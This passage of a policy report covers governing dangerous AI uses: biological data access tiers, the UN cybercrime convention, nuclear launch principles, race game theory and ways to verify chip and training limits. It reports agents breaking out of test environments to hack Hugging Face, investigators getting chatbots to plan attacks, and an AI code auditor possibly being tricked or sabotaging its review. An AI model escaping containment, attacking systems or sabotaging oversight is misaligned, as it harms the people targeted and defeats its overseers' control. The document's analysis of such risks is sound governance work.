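In the secure environment, researchers would send their code to the data and take away only checked results. They could not take out a model trained on the most hazardous material. An independent board would write the rules, and researchers could appeal its decisions. The rules would cover companies as well as scientists with government grants, unlike the NIH guidelines that followed Asilomar. They would not apply to data on a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing it quickly saves lives.

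This proposal comes closer to Joy's limits on knowledge than the protein designers' commitments do. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of such controls after the 2025 Asilomar meeting, but the five levels are only a suggestion. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the levels may be wrong, since some models predict how well a virus will spread using only its genetic sequence, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. They also think the scheme can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because anyone can copy data published abroad. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains NTI's proposal to restrict the tools as well, with stricter access for riskier ones.

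### Cyberattacks

The UN Convention against Cybercrime will be legally binding once it is in force. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 71 states and the European Union signed it at a two-day ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, by the United Nations' count. According to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, 40 states must go beyond signing and become parties before it enters into force. Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that Vietnam became the third state to ratify it, in April 2026.

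Members must outlaw acts such as breaking into computers and damaging data, whether or not the offender used AI. They must also outlaw making or selling hacking tools designed or adapted mainly for crime. That would cover a model trained to write ransomware and sold to gangs, but not a general coding model that finds flaws in software, even though criminals might find the general model more useful.

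The convention also requires intent, which makes it hard to apply when an AI agent attacks a computer without instructions. According to the Center on International Cooperation, agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If nobody at a company intended such an attack, prosecutors would struggle to apply a law written for human hackers. A duty on developers to contain their agents, with penalties for negligence, would suit the case better.

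The Global Call suggests forbidding the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. The second rule identifies the right danger, but a developer could not know in advance whether its model would break it, because that would depend on how quickly thousands of other organisations updated their software.

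The convention is mainly about criminals, but governments hack too. In 2015, UN members agreed to a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The promise MIRI suggests between the United States and China would repeat much of that norm with AI in mind, so it would add little unless it included a way to identify an attacker.

### Nuclear launch decisions

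No treaty in force among the nuclear powers forbids them to let a machine launch their weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts who may have nuclear weapons but not how their owners decide to use them. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed, though not in a treaty, that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The most detailed proposal came from an April 2026 conference at Asilomar on AI in nuclear and biological security. The conference secretariat adopted seven principles after discussions among more than 100 experts. The principles are guidance and do not bind governments or the experts who attended. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) would forbid AI systems to "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause" the use of nuclear weapons.

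The phrase "otherwise cause" is important because an AI system can shape a decision that a human formally makes. A president might have a few minutes to respond to a reported missile attack, with an AI system's assessment as the main evidence, and people under pressure tend to trust a machine's answer. The principles therefore require that officials be able to examine both the data and the reasoning behind the advice. States should deploy new warning and command systems only after showing that they reduce the risk of nuclear use.

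Governments should find the ban on automatic launch easy to accept, because few leaders want to hand over that decision. They would find it much harder to trust one another to keep the rule on advice, since a rival could check compliance only by inspecting some of the most secret computers in the world. But these rules would need to cover only the nine states that have nuclear weapons, not criminals with a downloaded model.

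### Deception and abusive images

International law hardly restricts lying. A 1936 League of Nations treaty required its parties to stop radio broadcasts that they knew or should have known were false and that were likely to damage understanding between countries. It does not cover a person who uses an AI model to write thousands of messages, each tailored to its reader.

The Global Call gives two possible rules, one forbidding AI systems to pass as human and the other forbidding the use of systems that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" of persuasion to manipulate large populations. The first is fairly clear, but the second would require a test of expert persuasion and a definition of manipulation that a ruling party and its opponents could both accept. Governments might also use the second rule to silence critics. The last of the Asilomar principles is much narrower and calls for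 safeguards against realistic AI-made falsehoods about nuclear and biological weapons, where a single convincing fake could start a crisis.

The law on abusive images is further along. The cybercrime convention is the first international treaty to make sharing intimate images without consent an offence, according to Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025). But it defines an intimate image as a recording that was private when someone made it. A fake nude made from a holiday photograph records no private moment, so a court could decide that the treaty does not cover it. Members may also limit the child abuse material offence to images of an existing person, which would exclude images of a wholly invented child. Negotiators could close both gaps by adding a few words, and governments can already close them in national law.

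### A person plans a toxin

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help make a protein toxin, then orders DNA for it from a company. Four parties have duties.

| Who | Duty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| User | Not to make, hold or use the toxin as a weapon | A crime in nearly every country |
| Developer | Refuse to help, and report serious threats | Largely voluntary in the United States |
| DNA supplier | Check the order and the customer | In the United States, mainly through rules for federally funded buyers |
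| State | Outlaw the weapon and enforce the law | Binding under the weapons conventions and Resolution 1540 |

The user's duty needs no new treaty, because existing law can already punish someone for possessing a biological weapon. Phillips (2026) reports in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* that an Ohio grand jury indicted a man in autumn 2026 for possessing ricin, a poison from castor beans, partly under a law on biological weapons. Prosecutors could bring the same charge against someone who had used a chatbot. But prosecution usually comes after the poison exists, so other people have to stop the plan earlier.

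A model's developer is the first who could notice misuse. Under the Asilomar principles, developers should assess a model's dangers before release and accept more oversight as the risks grow. Companies already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals are unreliable. In 2026, US government investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the power grid (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*).

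Reporting a user is harder than refusing a request. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026) retells a BBC investigation of a Brazilian farmer who, according to the police, discussed killing his young son with ChatGPT. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Police arrested him in June and found four bottles of unidentified substances. He denies any intent to harm the boy, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. He was released without charge after 54 days in custody, though the investigation continued.

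The company may have saved a child's life, or it may have deprived an innocent man of his freedom for two months. A duty to report would lead to more of both outcomes and require companies to monitor their customers' private conversations. A convention would need to specify how serious and specific a threat must be before a company has to report it.

If the chatbot helps, the DNA supplier still has a chance to stop the plan. American guidelines required federally funded scientists to order from companies that screen, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Letter to Prevent AI-Developed Biological Weapons*, but buyers using private money could order from companies that don't. A Senate bill would require every supplier in the country to check both orders and customers. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026),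 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in June 2026 in asking Congress for such a law. Suppliers that screen have a commercial reason to want the law, because they now pay for checks that competitors can skip.

Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that screening can also fail, because AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening software missed them. The biologists David Baker and George Church have proposed that suppliers also store a record of everything they make, which investigators could search only in an emergency, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024). These records would help investigators find whoever was responsible for an attack, but would not stop it. Neither measure would have caught the ricin in Ohio, because ricin comes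 from castor beans and can be made without ordering DNA.

The state has to put the other duties into law, punish suppliers that ignore them and decide whether a worrying conversation justifies an arrest. The Brazilian case also needed two governments to cooperate, because the company was in one country and the user in another. The cybercrime convention would give its members a 24-hour network for requesting such cooperation.

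### When the model is out of reach

If the person in this example downloads an open-weight model, the developer can no longer refuse or report anything. Leaving dangerous data out of training may not help either. Within a month of Evo 2's publication, a user had restored the missing data on human viruses and posted the altered model online, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The limits Bloomfield and colleagues propose would not have prevented this, because they apply only to new data, and the genomes of known viruses were already public.

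Criminals have noticed the same advantage. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). A convention that relied on developers to refuse harmful requests and report them would have missed the attackers who used open models, but it might have caught some of those with resold access if the companies had noticed who was really using the accounts.

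Governments could instead apply the developer's duty before publication. A company would have to test what its model could do with the safeguards removed, and keep the model private if it proved too dangerous. But a single country outside the agreement could publish a comparable model, and criminals in every member country could download it. The rule would also stop honest researchers from using the model, which a ban on misuse was supposed to avoid.

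Another answer is to restrict access to the things an attacker needs besides a model. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who supported the protein designers' commitments, argued that governments should control the machines that make proteins, "not the AI research itself", in a post quoted by DailyAI. A DNA company can refuse a suspicious order regardless of which model the customer used. Restricting new data on pathogens could also help. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that it would make open-weight models safer to publish, because users would have less pathogen data to retrain them on.

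For cyberattacks, the equivalent is to protect the targets. The National Cyber Security Centre found that the recent attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. However, many hospitals and small firms do not follow good practice. Good practice may also become less effective if open-weight models learn to find unknown flaws as well as Mythos did, because those flaws would not yet have patches.

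The approach works best for biological weapons, because an attacker has to obtain materials and handle them successfully. It offers much less protection against deception and fake intimate images. Anyone with a computer and a photograph can make a fake image, and websites and courts can act only after someone has shared or reported it.

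## Models of rivalry and defection

The most common objection to limits on AI research is that rivals will overtake whoever stops. People who build AI often agree. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the labs' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did.

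### The race as a game

Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to restrain their AI research or to race. If both restrain, each gets 6, in units that stand for everything its government cares about. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 3. The numbers are illustrative.

Racing is the better choice for each country, whatever its rival does. It yields 10 instead of 6 against a rival that shows restraint, and 3 instead of 0 against a rival that races. So both countries race and get 3 each, although they would have had 6 each if both had shown restraint. Promising restraint does not help, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

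Now suppose that if one or both countries race, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −50 to each. A country that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of getting 10 and a 10 per cent chance of getting −50, so its expected payoff is 4.

| What happens | Payoff with no risk | Payoff with a 10% risk | Payoff with a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| You race alone | 10 | 4 | 9.4 |
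| Your rival races alone | 0 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Both race | 3 | −2.3 | 2.5 |

With a 10 per cent risk, a country should restrain if it expects its rival to restrain, because a payoff of 6 is better than 4, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race, because −2.3 is better than −5. The game now has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and a joint race, and in each of them neither country can gain by changing course on its own. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff only for a country that is at least 57 per cent confident that its rival will restrain.

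One game changes into the other at a risk of about 6.7 per cent, where racing alone is worth 6, the same as joint restraint. This makes disagreement about the risk a serious problem. If one government believes the risk is 10 per cent and the other believes it is 1 per cent, the less worried one will race whatever its rival does. The more worried one can see this, so it will race too. The less worried government would still prefer joint restraint, worth 6, to this race, worth about 2.5, so it has good reason to sign an agreement but also to cheat on it.

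### Which game governments are playing

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, works out how high the risk of catastrophe must be for the race to become a stag hunt. The risk must exceed 10 per cent if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, compared with nobody building superintelligence. If the harm and the benefit would be equally large, it must exceed 50 per cent. One reader objected that an ageing leader might value winning far more than this suggests, because superintelligence could let them live indefinitely. The teacher doubted that many government officials think this way but conceded that company bosses might.

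Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, also take into account how much haste helps. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. They call the value of getting there first A, the value of coming second B, and the expected cost of a catastrophe to each country c. A cautious country has a chance x of beating a hasty one. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

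(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma when c is larger. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and a cautious country has a 25 per cent chance of winning. Hurrying then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of gaining an extra 8, which is worth 2. If the expected cost of a catastrophe is more than 2, joint caution becomes stable. A huge prize is therefore not enough to make racing rational, because haste also has to improve the odds of winning it.

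Repeated dealings can support cooperation too, since a country that cheats today may face retaliation tomorrow. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the game ends when someone builds AGI. The threat of retaliation works best when AGI is unlikely to be built soon and both countries earn more from AI in the meantime by being cautious. It would do much less to support an agreement signed when governments think AGI is a year away.

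Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for an American race undermines itself, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding risks that accumulate over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

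*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. Both countries therefore cut safety to the minimum. This result follows from the formula, which omits the possibility of a catastrophe that hurts both sides. The paper justifies the formula on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a more distant one. This is a claim about what leaders worry about, and the dispute over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on whether that claim is true.

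### Catching a cheat

Inspection can give a government reason to comply with an agreement even if it thinks the risk is only 1 per cent. Let G be what a country gains by cheating undetected and L what it loses if inspectors catch it, both compared with complying. Complying is the better choice when the chance of detection exceeds G/(G + L).

If the less worried government cheats undetected, it races alone and gains 3.4 over joint restraint. If inspectors catch it, its rival starts racing too, and the cheating government loses about 3.5. The chance of detection must therefore be at least 49 per cent to deter cheating. If other countries also imposed sanctions that lowered the cheating government's payoff by 5, a chance of about 29 per cent would be enough.

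Negotiators can also reduce G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement would least improve the first defector's chances of winning the race. By this standard, MIRI's plan to monitor every large cluster of chips is better than a mere promise not to train large models, because a defector would have to start with very little hardware.

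In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works through a more elaborate example in which a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating a bad bet. But a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68 per cent of the time. Countries that feared for their survival would probably insist on a much higher chance of detection.

The threat to resume racing also has to be believable. The worked example assumes that two racers create no more danger than one. If a second racer would push the risk above about 15 per cent, a country that discovered cheating would do better to stay paused. Gan finds the same problem in a very pessimistic scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would not want to resume racing during the first six months of a pause, so no amount of monitoring could deter its rival from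 cheating. A government that fears AI is keener to sign an agreement, but its threat to retaliate can be less believable.

### When information makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams cannot make agreements. Each team has a random level of skill and can gain speed by giving up safety. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and the more safety it has given up, the more likely a disaster becomes.

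Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when skill can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all safety precautions and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being reckless. Hostility between teams also raises the risk. If five teams know nothing about anyone's skill, halving their hostility cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

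In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. When all the teams know one another's skill, a team slightly behind has reason to take risks to catch up, and the leader then takes risks to stay ahead. A leader with a large and well-known lead can be careful. Full openness can still be safer than each team knowing only its own skill if skill matters little and hostility between teams is low.

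This is a reason for caution about exchanging information before there are any limits, because two governments that learned they were almost level might both speed up. It does not mean that inspectors would make an agreement dangerous, since the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no agreement to inspect.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that another drawback of inspection is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to deter cheating, but what they see may also help their own government win a war or an arms race. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing else of military value, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

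Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. But the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

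The largest AI data centres, like warships, are hard to hide, but what happens inside them is easier to conceal. MIRI's draft gives inspectors access to code and training data, which would make cheating harder, but a rival could also learn from it how to build better models. Gan's calculations count only the resources that monitoring uses, not this danger. Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse where the government keeps more secrets and the military runs the sites. This suggests that China might find inspections harder to accept than the United States would, although American companies also have valuable secrets to protect.

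### The American lead

How soon a rival would overtake the United States depends first on the size of the US lead. Finke puts the lead over China at around seven months. Gan uses a range of four to eight months, taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan argues, however, that catching up with a leader that had stopped would take longer than the lead, because the follower learns from the leader's advances and would have less and less left to learn. Gan assumes a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, which are consistent only if about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Nobody has measured that share. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, but they do not allow for this slowdown.

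If Gan is right, the United States could pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead. In his pessimistic scenario, a 12-month American pause devoted to safety research cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length cuts it only slightly further, to 27 per cent. But these results assume that the first country to finish makes the other's AI safe too, perhaps by stopping it. After a 24-month joint pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent with this assumption and 79 per cent without it.

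An agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months while research stands still, so a country that cheats later has more chips to use. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a joint pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating increasingly quickly, and in the main example the agreement stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Limiting the production of new chips should also help, since the problem comes from their growing number.

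A smaller American lead in computing capacity would make China harder to deter. If China were still six months behind but had as much computing capacity as the United States, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it at the start would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

When one country has a large lead, the country behind has less reason to sign a convention. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a winner-takes-all race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under their formulas and the settings of their first example, two equal rivals can sustain a joint pause if both think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If one rival is so far ahead that it would win 88 per cent of the time when both follow the same policy, the other will not join until the ratio reaches about 3.6, because it would probably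 lose a careful race and has a better chance of winning if it rushes. Over much of the range between these two ratios, the leader pauses anyway and the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

The two models therefore differ on whether a large American lead would help. It would give Washington more time to respond to cheating but also give Beijing more reason to cheat.

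### Where the payoffs come from

None of these models measures what a government wants. Gan says there is no evidence to guide two of his most important values, the worth of surviving and the worth of being in control. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, although the worked example shows how much can go wrong when they don't. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising, which would favour a pause. But they rely mainly on public statements, Western polls and new government institutions, which are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe.

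The models also treat a country as one person with one set of aims. A president facing an election may care more about the next year than about the long-term payoff, and a company may lobby against a pause that would benefit its country. But according to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that the uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

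When a model has two stable outcomes, even the right payoffs don't determine which one will happen. In Gan's model, a joint race remains stable after both countries have accepted monitoring if each expects the other to cheat. The models are still useful for testing the claim that racing is inevitable. Anyone who makes that claim has to believe that leaders think the risk is small, do not much mind a catastrophe, or cannot trust or check one another.

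### Pledges that wait for others

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours one Saturday in September 2026. Their proposals depended on one another's cooperation and, to some extent, on government regulation, as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) says. The companies could make this dependence explicit with a conditional pledge, which takes effect only when enough others have made the same promise.

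In the game with a 10 per cent risk, a conditional pledge removes the danger of going first because it takes effect only if the rival also signs. If the rival signs, both get 6. If it does not, the country can race as before and gets −2.3, rather than the −5 it would get by restraining alone. Signing is also worthwhile in the original prisoner's dilemma, since 6 is better than 3, but each side could then gain 4 by cheating. The pledge does not solve this problem, so inspectors would have to deal with it.

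The condition that triggers a pledge is hard to choose. Suppose four companies consider a pledge that binds its signers to slow down once any three have signed. If the risk seems small, each company would most like to stay out and race while the other three hold back, so all four may wait. Requiring all four signatures removes that temptation because a company that refuses to sign keeps its rivals racing too. But it lets any one of them block the pledge, much as Joliot-Curie's refusal ruined Szilard's plan in 1939, and it does not restrain a fifth company that nobody thought to include.

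Which countries join a treaty matters more than how many join, and this is the weakness of Miotti's two-country rule. Finke instead imagines an agreement that starts with China and all NATO members, and expects them to press other countries to join.

A pledge would also need to let companies withdraw if one of them broke it, and they would have to agree in advance on who decides whether a breach has occurred. If each company could withdraw on suspicion alone, a false rumour about a secret training run might restart the race.

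## Whether compliance could be checked

A rumour about a secret training run would do less damage if governments could find out whether it was true. Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement. MIRI's draft treaty limits training and bans some research. The two rules need very different checks because testing a research idea takes far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

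### Finding the chips that already exist

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways for the United States and China to check each other's compliance. They assumed that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars, and they wanted checks that would make a forbidden training run take at least a hundred times as long. They preferred tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because a government could split a large run among many small sites.

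Each country would declare where its AI chips were. Inspectors would compare a random sample with the declared list, then install cameras and monitored exits so that nobody could move the chips unnoticed. The START treaty on nuclear weapons provides a precedent for such continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart judged that countries could set up most of this system in less than two years if governments let the inspectors in.

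Counting declared chips reveals nothing about undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) asks how small a hidden site would have to be for outsiders to miss it. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI has found the data centres that house the chips in just 15 per cent of cases, although it looked only for large data centres.

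The easiest way to spot a data centre from above is by its cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site shrinks.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
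| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |
| 16 (the draft treaty's limit) | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller sites. Electricity records have the same weakness, because a site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those.

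These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government were hiding a cluster, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even a cluster of 10,000 would pass the draft treaty's training limit in little more than a day, though it would need about 19 months to match the computation used for Grok 4. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than civilian researchers can, but their abilities are secret, so it is hard to say whether the government would face the 49 per cent chance of detection that deterred cheating in the worked example.

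### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), Scher guessed that about three factories make all the main processor parts. Inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory and track it to a declared data centre. If that worked, anyone cheating would have to rely on chips that were already missing when the agreement began.

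Export controls show that chips can be diverted after they leave the factory. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, yet smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025, by one estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), from the research centre CSET. If each chip equalled one H100, they would fill about 28,000 clusters of the size the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. A treaty would have an advantage over export controls because China would have agreed to help find the chips, but Chinese officials would also have a year or more during negotiations to hide some.

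Chips could also report their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply to work out the farthest away it could be. The chip would sign the reply with a secret digital key. Existing chips may not be secure enough to stop an owner from extracting the key, which would let another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart thought a dependable version would take two to four years.

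### Inspecting what the chips do

A declared data centre could still host a forbidden training run. The simplest check is for inspectors to read the code, which they could do today if the owner allowed it. Most other methods are meant to reveal less about the owner's work, but they need more development. The lead times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024.

| Method | How it works | Lead time | Main weakness |
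|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Inspectors confirm that the site draws no power | Less than 1 year | Permitted work stops too |
| Slow connections | Small groups of chips can exchange little data with the rest of the world | Less than 1 year | New training methods may need less data exchange |
| Power signatures | Inspectors record the power used by permitted work, then watch for anything different | Less than 2 years | The owner may tamper with the first recording |
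| Repeating part of the work | A data centre trusted by both sides reruns samples of a declared training run | 1 to 5 years | The owner must hand over code, and both sides must trust the hardware |
| Guard processors | A second processor in a tamper-proof case records or restricts what the AI chip does | 2 to 5 years | Either side may fear a hidden flaw |

Slow connections between groups of chips would hinder training a model more than running it. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data to correct its parameters, while chips that answer users' questions mainly send out text. Inspectors could therefore let groups of about 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but allow very little data to pass between groups. Scher and Thiergart considered this one of the most promising methods because it uses existing equipment and requires no access to code. However,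 it would make generating images and video harder, and researchers are steadily reducing the data that distributed training requires.

An early treaty would be expensive because most of the less intrusive tools are unfinished. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a LessWrong post by David (in Somerville) (2026), argues that if a pause on training were agreed today, data centres would probably have to shut down, and that better tools would let them restart. The author is not an expert, but the argument is consistent with the survey's lead times. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Chinese and Western researchers, also found that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

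### What laboratory tests have found

Most work on checking compliance consists of designs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that programs could recognise AI training in cooperative data centres, but that nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their training. Such tests have since begun to appear.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, to detect hidden AI training. Their program had no access to the operator's code, data or model. It was 98 per cent accurate across nine types of chip, but its detection rate fell to 43 per cent against one previously unseen disguise. The readings come from the operator's own machine, so an inspector would have to make sure that nobody had altered them.

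Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided that problem by clamping a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. A program learned the current's patterns when the chip was idle or answering queries, without needing examples of cheating, and raised an alarm at anything different. Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among the permitted work, and the program detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

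The weak point is the calibration recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a recording of about 28 minutes, the program completely missed one type of hidden training and raised no alarm on honest work. Inspectors would have to be sure what the chip was doing during that recording, which probably means looking at the code at least once.

Kimpson tested one chip running one small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might cope by looking for alarms on thousands of chips at once, which a large training run would cause, but none of these experiments tested that or involved one country inspecting another's data centre. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, described those working on the technology as a small group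 of engineers.

### Twenty-eight ways to check a research ban

In his 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), he listed 28 mechanisms that might help, without deciding which research governments should forbid. He was concerned about three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, a known company that breaks the rules, and academics or hobbyists who continue the research despite the ban.

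| What the mechanisms deal with | Number | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Someone must talk or leave a trace |
| Known high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, advance registration of research plans | No help against undeclared groups |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training code, scans of what AI models are asked to do | No help with hidden chips |
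| The spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Tight security for advanced models and algorithms | Useless once a model or method is public |

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to detect secret projects. He cites the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. But the SEC can pay its informants out of fines, while a government with a secret AI project is unlikely to pay a fine, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards. Whistleblowers can also take a long time to come forward, as Pasechnik's late defection from the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

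Resident auditors would work full-time inside the companies most capable of forbidden research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Dario Amodei has asked AI companies to admit outside evaluators in a similar way, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* (McKay, 2026). An auditor can question staff, read records and notice when a team stops talking about its work. But an AI auditor would have to recognise a forbidden idea among thousands of permitted software changes, which is harder than inspecting a reactor, a fixed machine with known hazards. The company could also move the work to an undeclared site.

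AI could help with the volume of material to be inspected. Under this proposal, a model would read all the code and experiment records at a high-risk company and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Programmers already use automated tools, including AI, to find bugs and security flaws. But it would be difficult to prove to a foreign government that the model had received all the records and reviewed them properly. A developer might trick the model into approving forbidden code, and the model might make mistakes or even sabotage the review. It would also need to judge the importance of new research better than most experts did in 2017, when the transformer looked like an advance in translation.

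Several cheaper measures would catch mainly careless people. Five or more employees from different divisions could sign a statement that their company was doing no forbidden research, much as American executives must certify their companies' accounts. Companies could register their research plans in advance, which would prevent accidental violations and make it harder to plead ignorance. Scher also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

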